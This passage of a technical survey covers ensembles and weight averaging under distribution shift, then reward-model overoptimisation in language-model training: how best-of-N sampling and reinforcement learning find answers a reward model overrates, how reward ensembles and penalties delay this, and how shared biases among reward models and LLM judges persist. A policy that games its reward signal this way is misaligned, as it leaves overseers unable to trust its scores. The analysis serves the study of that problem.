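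The Gaussian-process assumption also fits DiWA poorly. Under that assumption, networks that start from the same weights and minimise squared error on the same data end up with nearly the same function, whatever the order of the examples. The variance in the formula comes mostly from random starting weights, but DiWA's members all start from the same weights. The experiments are better evidence than the formula that DiWA's members differ in ways that help the average. On OfficeHome, errors differed more between networks from separate runs than between networks from the same run, and averaging helped more when the errors differed more.

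### Diluting many false cues

*Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation, that averaging can help even when the models use spurious features. If the models rely on different misleading cues, those cues often lead to different wrong answers after a shift, and averaging weakens the effect of each cue.

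Their example has three classes: dogs, cows and camels. In training, dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model uses the animal's shape and the background, and another uses its shape and fur. Given a brown dog on grass, the first model's scores for dog, cow and camel are (0.4, 0.6, 0), so it predicts "cow". The second model's scores are (0.4, 0, 0.6), so it predicts "camel". Averaging the scores gives (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and the combined prediction is "dog", which is correct.

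The toy model generalises this example. Each of two models uses two core features and three spurious ones, and each feature adds 1 to the score of the class it points to. Core features always point to the right class. After the shift, each spurious feature keeps its old relation to the label with probability 1 − p, and otherwise points to one of the three classes at random. With p = 0.9, a spurious feature points to the right class 40% of the time and to each wrong class 30% of the time.

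A single model errs if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, giving that class three points against the right class's two. This has probability 2 × 0.3³ = 5.4%. If two point to one wrong class and the third points to the other wrong class, the right class ties with a wrong one at two points. That happens 16.2% of the time, and half of those ties produce an error, so the total error is 13.5%. Lin and colleagues' first proposition gives 8.1%, but their simulations agree with 13.5%.

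In an ensemble of two models with no features in common, the right class starts with four points, and a wrong class needs at least four of the six spurious features to tie, so the error falls to 2.7%. The same kind of count shows how quickly this benefit shrinks when the models share spurious features.

| Spurious features shared, out of three | Error of one model | Error of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
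| 0 | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 13.5% | 13.5% |

When the models share all three spurious features, they make the same mistakes and averaging doesn't help, even if their core features differ. Averaging also fails if the shift turns every spurious feature towards the same wrong class. One model then has three points for the wrong class and two for the right one, and the ensemble has six and four.

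Lin and colleagues tested the idea with MultiColorMNIST, in which 32 coloured patches accompany each digit and every patch's colour identifies the digit in training. At p = 0.8, a single network reached 49.3% accuracy on shifted images, an ensemble of two reached 56.0% and an ensemble of sixteen reached 64.9%. In SingleColorMNIST, where all the patches show the same colour, a single network reached 27.9% and an ensemble of sixteen reached 27.8%. A model that used only the colour would get 28%, since the colour is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8/10. The networks apparently all learned this shortcut, much like the ensemble members that shared a simple feature in Shah and colleagues' experiments.

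This explanation partly overlaps with the one based on variance. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view account, cues that differ between seeds add variance, while a cue that every network learns adds bias. The two explanations differ on which shifts averaging can handle. Images with conflicting colours never appear in either colour dataset's training data, so both shifts involve new kinds of input in the sense of Ramé and colleagues, yet averaging helps on only one. Whether the members make different mistakes is therefore a better guide to when averaging helps than the type of shift.

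Lin and colleagues point to real images that WiSE-FT classifies correctly even though the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks both get them wrong. These were much more common than images that both networks get right and WiSE-FT gets wrong, especially on shifted data. Their theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern is not specific to spurious features, because any two models whose errors partly cancel can produce a correct average.

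The toy model also suggests why weight averaging sometimes beats prediction averaging under shift. Each model has one set of weights that selects features and another that classifies them. Adding each set across two models and then multiplying the sums gives a shared feature a weight of 2 × 2 = 4, compared with 1 for a feature that only one model uses. Adding the models' predictions gives these features weights of 2 and 1. Weight averaging therefore emphasises shared features more, which helps if they are mostly core features and hurts if they are mostly spurious.

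### Matching the confidence of a standard and a robust model

Averaging can also combine models trained in different ways. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) paired a standard model with one trained to be more robust. Depending on the dataset, the robust model was a network trained without certain misleading inputs, a pretrained network with only its last layer fine-tuned, or zero-shot CLIP. They calibrated both models on in-distribution validation data, using temperature scaling to match each model's average confidence to its accuracy, and then averaged the predicted probabilities.

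Calibration matters because an overconfident model can outweigh a better one. Suppose the robust model gives the right class odds of 4 to 1 against a wrong class, while the standard model favours the wrong class by 1.5 to 1. Adding their scores multiplies the odds, so the right class wins by 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1. If overconfidence makes the standard model's scores five times too large, its odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the wrong class wins. Kumar and colleagues prove that adding the scores of two calibrated models is the best way to combine them on ID data if the classes are equally common and the models' outputs are independent given the label.

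The table gives average accuracy on 11 natural shifts, including new countries, new animal species and changes from sketches to photographs.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Calibrated ensemble | 90.3% | 74.5% |

On three further datasets, including Waterbirds, the shift reverses a spurious correlation. The ensemble's OOD accuracy on these was between those of its two members, as the theory predicts. The reported averages imply about 75% for the ensemble, 83% for the robust model and 61% for the standard one. The robust model alone is better when the cue used by the standard model strongly indicates the wrong answer.

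Over all 14 datasets, calibration raised the ensemble's OOD accuracy from 73.1% to 74.7%. Choosing the members' weights to maximise ID accuracy instead gave only 72.1%, because the standard model does better on ID data.

Lin and colleagues found the same problem in WiSE-FT. Their fine-tuned CLIP model was 37% accurate on ImageNet-A but had an average confidence above 70%. They reduced its overconfidence by training it on softened labels and on blends of pairs of images. Averaging the resulting network with the zero-shot one raised accuracy under shift from 63.0% to 64.9%, with almost no change on ImageNet. Scaling down the weights of the ordinary fine-tuned network improved accuracy nearly as much, which suggests that most of the improvement came from better-matched confidence.

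### Whether pretraining or averaging is the source

WiSE-FT has effective robustness relative to models trained only on ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP already lies well above the trend line for those models, and fine-tuning moves it back towards the line. Compared with the fully fine-tuned network, WiSE-FT gains only 0.6 points of accuracy on ImageNet but 8.3 points under shift.

That comparison includes the robustness inherited from the zero-shot network. To separate out the effect of averaging, we can compare the averaged network's accuracy with the mean accuracy of the two networks that went into it. By that measure, WiSE-FT gains 5.4 points on ImageNet and 5.9 under shift when all layers are fine-tuned, and 2.8 and 2.9 when only the last layer is. Averaging improves both accuracies by about the same amount, so most of the extra gain under shift appears to come from the zero-shot network. This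 division is rough, because a point of accuracy is harder to gain at some levels than at others.

Kumar and colleagues' control experiment supports the same interpretation. Averaged over six natural shifts, an ensemble of one standard and one robust model reached 76.5% OOD accuracy, compared with 76.2% for two robust models and 68.8% for two standard models. Replacing one of the two robust models with a standard one thus barely changed OOD accuracy, but it raised ID accuracy from 89.7% to 91.8%. Averaging two standard models did not produce comparable robustness, which agrees with Abe and colleagues' results for ensembles trained from scratch.

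Averaging still seems to provide a benefit that gentler fine-tuning does not. In the WiSE-FT experiments, Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate and the length of training, and tried a penalty for moving away from the zero-shot weights. None of the resulting networks matched WiSE-FT's best combinations of ImageNet and OOD accuracy. Only other forms of weight averaging did, such as a running average of the weights during fine-tuning.

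The soups are harder to interpret. The uniform soup was 0.4 points less accurate on ImageNet than the best single network but 3.6 points more accurate under shift, so ID accuracy does not explain its gain. However, the best and second-best networks on ImageNet differed by 4 points under shift, so accuracy under shift did not closely track ImageNet accuracy among the fine-tuned networks. Some of the soup's advantage may come from including networks that fine-tuning had changed less. Comparing the soup with single networks of equal ImageNet accuracy, chosen for their accuracy under shift, would show how much of the gain remains. The main DomainBed results cannot settle the question either, because they include accuracy only on the unseen domains.

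## Ensembles of reward models under optimisation

When developers train a language model to score well with a reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, the training shifts the distribution of answers towards those that the reward model overrates. In most of the earlier cases, the shift was unrelated to the model's own mistakes. Larger reward models and ensembles both postpone the resulting damage. Ensembles work better when their members are pretrained separately, but optimisation still amplifies the mistakes that all members share.

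### How optimisation finds overrated answers

Developers usually build a reward model by giving a pretrained language model a new last layer that outputs a single score. They fine-tune it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the answer a person preferred. If the answers score $s_1$ and $s_2$, the model's probability that people prefer the first is $1/(1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)})$, and training maximises the probability of the recorded choices.

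A second language model, called the policy, writes the answers. In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's weights in many small steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Either way, the answers drift from those in the reward model's training data. The usual measure of this drift is the KL divergence between the new and original distributions of answers. For best-of-N sampling it is about log N − (N−1)/N, or 5.9 for N = 1,000.

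Choosing the highest-scoring answer tends to select one whose score is too high, even when no answer looks unusual. Suppose the true quality of the answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance v. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of $3.24\sqrt{1+v}$ but an average quality of only $3.24/\sqrt{1+v}$. With v = 1, the score is 4.58 and the quality is 2.29. Averaging five such reward models with independent errors reduces v to 0.2 and raises the quality to 2.96. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, averaging reduces v only to 0.8 and raises the quality to 2.41.

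In this example, more selection always improves quality, though by less than it raises the score. Quality can fall if some errors are much larger. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but outscores every good one. The chance of picking such an answer is 1% with N = 10, 10% with N = 100 and 63% with N = 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates this problem with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post by making the highest scores unreliable, and describes it as a winner's curse that becomes more likely as N grows. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because a type of answer that the original policy almost never wrote can become common.

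### Reward-model size and the peak in true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the damage from overoptimisation depends on the size of the reward model. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each smaller model and scored the policy's answers with the gold model.

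The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They attribute β mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller β. In the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β), so halving β alone would double both. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for reward models of every size. The peak there is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a height of βd. If α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

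Larger reward models tolerate more optimisation, but the formulas still predict an eventual decline. More training comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance at any size. The policy's size made less difference. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

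A riddle from the experiments shows the process on a small scale: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest among ten answers, but ranked a sentence about a tornado highest among 100. It scored the tornado sentence at 0.90 and the sponge at 0.23, whereas the gold model scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored a later answer about potholes at 0.55, above the sponge.

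Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. This resembles the linear trend between ID and OOD performance in image classifiers. But in the later *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), validation loss did not separate good seeds from bad ones. Of the five reward models compared, the one with the highest validation loss showed no decline in gold score, while others with lower losses did.

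The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preferences, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original study gave no explicit law for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data.

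Size alone does not protect current reward models from exploitation. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open-source models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs consisting of a good answer and one that exploits a weakness of reward models. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but some did worse than chance on particular exploits. The model with 20 billion parameters did worse than one with 3 billion on most types of exploit. The models come from different families, so, unlike Gao and colleagues' experiment, this is not a controlled test of size.

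### Taking the mean or the minimum

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in a similar set-up, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and reward models of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data with different seeds, which set the initial weights of the last layer and the order of the data. They combined the members' scores by taking the mean, by taking the minimum, or by subtracting a multiple of the members' variance from the mean.

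In best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500 with 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% when labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. The gain on individual prompts was more modest, with the ensembles' answers beating a single model's about 58% of the time when labels were noisy. Taking the mean of the members' rewards and taking the minimum gave nearly the same win rate, but the gold score eventually declined under the mean and not under the minimum.

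The method of combining the members' scores made more difference in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons against single models, and the minimum won 57.9%. When the policy optimised the mean score, the variance among the members increased about 2.5-fold during training, because the policy moved towards answers they disagreed on. With the variance penalty, the variance increased by only about 20%.

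Taking the minimum of the members' scores can be safer than taking their mean. Suppose all five members give a good answer a score of 3, while four give a bad answer 0 and the fifth gives it 20. The bad answer has a higher mean than the good one (4 against 3) but a lower minimum (0 against 3). For ordinary errors, however, the minimum is a worse estimate of quality. If the five errors are independent and normal with variance 1, their mean has a variance of 0.20 and their minimum has a variance of 0.45. The minimum should therefore help most when optimisation is strong enough to find rare, very large errors.

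Even the conservative methods alone did not fully prevent the gold score from declining during reinforcement learning. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 on the KL divergence prevented the decline and did not noticeably limit the gold score reached. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which held back the policy's improvement.

The benefit of ensembling did not shrink as the reward models grew. With noisy labels and best-of-N sampling, the ensemble mean's win rate against single models of the same size was about 58% for the two smaller sizes and 72% for the largest. If increasing size and averaging only removed the same variance, the benefit would more likely have shrunk with size.

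### Why separate pretraining helps

All of Coste and colleagues' ensemble members started from the same pretrained network. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how much this limits an ensemble. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, each with a different seed that set its initial weights and its sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. One type of ensemble combined five reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, and the other combined five fine-tuned from different pretrained models.

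The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the chosen answer beat one from the original policy, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. The summaries are of Reddit posts (N = 64), and the assistant answers are replies in a conversation (N = 32).

| Task and size of each member | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | Five pretraining seeds, mean | Five pretraining seeds, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
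| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 84.1 |
| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 88.3 |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 | 77.6 |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 79.2 |

Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed beat those that varied the fine-tuning seed in every row. The mean beat the minimum in every row but the first. This fits the example above, since choosing among at most 64 answers finds fewer extreme errors than choosing among 12,500. The minimum is also sensitive to arbitrary shifts in the scores. Training on pairs determines only the differences between scores, so a member's scores for a prompt can all be shifted by any constant. This doesn't change which answer has the highest mean, but it can make the minimum follow whichever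 member has the lowest scores. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty to keep the scores near zero.

One test of why pretraining matters used other reward models to score the summary that one model had chosen from 64. At the largest size, the model that chose the summaries scored them 2.21 points above a random summary. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by reward models with the same pretraining but different fine-tuning, and 1.68 when measured by models with different pretraining. Different fine-tuning thus removed 0.25 points of apparent gain, and different pretraining removed another 0.28.

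Shared pretraining therefore acts like the shared training set of a deep ensemble, and averaging can reduce the errors it causes only if the members are pretrained separately. The problem would be hard to detect with ordinary validation data, because accuracy on it varied by about one percentage point or less across the 25 models.

The first table also allows a rough comparison with larger single models. An ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models (3.85 billion parameters in total) did about as well as a single 3-billion-parameter model on summaries (85.0% versus 85.3%) and slightly better on assistant answers (79.2% versus 77.9%). An ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models did worse on both tasks than a single 770-million-parameter model. Averaging can therefore replace size only when the individual models are good enough.

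Reinforcement learning optimises more strongly against the reward models. The next table gives the larger model's average score for assistant answers after training with each of three KL penalties. A smaller penalty allows more optimisation. The ensembles use the mean of their members' scores.

| Reward models | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 220 million | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
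| Five fine-tuning seeds, 220 million | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds, 220 million | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| One of 770 million | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, 770 million | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| Five pretraining seeds, 770 million | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.29 |
| One of 3 billion | 1.59 | 2.02 | 2.32 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, 3 billion | 1.65 | 2.15 | 2.48 |
| Five pretraining seeds, 3 billion | 1.72 | 2.20 | 2.55 |

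With a strong penalty, the choice of reward model hardly matters. As the penalty weakens, the smallest single model fails first, and both larger size and separate pretraining delay the decline. The real decline probably starts earlier than measured here, because the judging model was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. When the answers were judged by PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data, further optimisation made them worse in more cases.

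Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so other work has tried ensembles that need less. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one reward model three output layers and found that it performed about as well as three separate models. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of reward models fine-tuned with different settings. A policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Averaging ten models instead of six further delayed the decline in the policy's performance but did not raise its peak. The averaged model also beat an ordinary ensemble, but that ensemble had only two members.

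As in Lin and colleagues' toy model, averaging weights reduces reliance on features that few runs learn, but not on a misleading feature that every run learns. The averaged models must also share their pretraining, so the method cannot use the extra variety that Eisenstein and colleagues found between separately pretrained models.

### A preference for lists that every member shared

Reward models that were pretrained separately could still all make the same mistake. In the assistant data, about 8% of answers were lists, and these were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against three of the five separately pretrained reward models, or against the ensemble, about half of the answers were lists. On the Reddit task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. When the goal was factual accuracy, every member led the policy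 to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which leave less room for error.

A small preference shared by every member of an ensemble can change the policy substantially. Suppose reinforcement learning maximises the average score minus λ times the KL divergence from the original policy. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{s/\lambda}$, where s is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose also that 8% of the original answers are lists, and that every member gives lists a bonus of 0.12 but otherwise scores them like other answers. With λ = 0.05, the odds of a list grow by a factor of $e^{2.4}$, or about 11, and the share of lists rises from 8% to 49%. Using the members' mean or minimum score, or penalising variance between their scores, does not remove the bonus, because all members agree on it.

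Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves the policy into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes this point mathematically by showing that, as an ensemble grows, the policy trained on it converges to the best policy for the members' average reward, including any bias they share.

Coste and colleagues may have reached a more optimistic conclusion because they reversed labels at random, so the added noise did not favour any particular kind of answer. But human judgements can have consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every reward model trained on those judgements can learn the same biases.

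Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that reinforcement learning for language models has moved towards rewards that a program or known answer can verify, which allow much longer training. Counselling and creative writing have no such check. When they trained on these tasks against a preference reward model, its score kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. They had a language model inspect the policy's answers during training and write penalties for behaviour that the reward model seemed to favour wrongly. This allowed longer training and improved the benchmark results. Unlike averaging reward models, such a penalty can counter a mistake that they all make, provided the inspecting model notices it.

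### Shared errors in separately built language models

An ensemble might gain more variety from models built by different companies. Developers make reward models from language models, so the errors that language models share give some idea of how much variety to expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

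| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Average agreement when both are wrong | Agreement from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. For two models from different companies on Helm, the fitted regression implies agreement of 52% if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy, and 74% if both are one above. The best models, which one would most want in an ensemble, therefore add less variety to it.

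The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, which may make the agreement look more surprising than it is. If three quarters of wrong answers went to one tempting option and the rest were split evenly between two others, two independent models that were both wrong would agree 59% of the time. The questions that accurate models miss also tend to be harder, and on these one wrong option may be especially tempting or the official answer may be wrong. Whatever the cause, a vote cannot correct a mistake that most members of an ensemble make, but the cause does affect whether different training would make the models less alike.

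Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, criticise an older measure, error consistency, for treating two different wrong answers as agreement and for ignoring the models' probabilities. Their own measure, CAPA, is

$$\kappa=\frac{A-C}{1-C}.$$

A is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities. C is the agreement expected from independent models that give the correct answer the same average probability as the two models do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong answers. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Across 130 models, κ between models from different developers rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty seems to explain little of the trend.

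A weakness of CAPA is that it depends on how confident the models are. Suppose two identical models give the correct one of four options a probability of 70% on every question and each wrong option 10%. Then A = 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, and C is also 0.52, so κ is 0 even though the models are the same. If more capable models are also more confident, κ could rise without their errors becoming more alike. Goel and colleagues report the same trend with other measures, so confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation. CAPA also assumes, like Kim and colleagues' baseline, that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

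Both studies measured errors on multiple-choice questions. They did not test reward-model ensembles, but they did test language models as judges of other models' answers, which is close to what a reward model does. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjustment for accuracy. A policy optimised against several such judges would still be rewarded for the mistakes the judges share.
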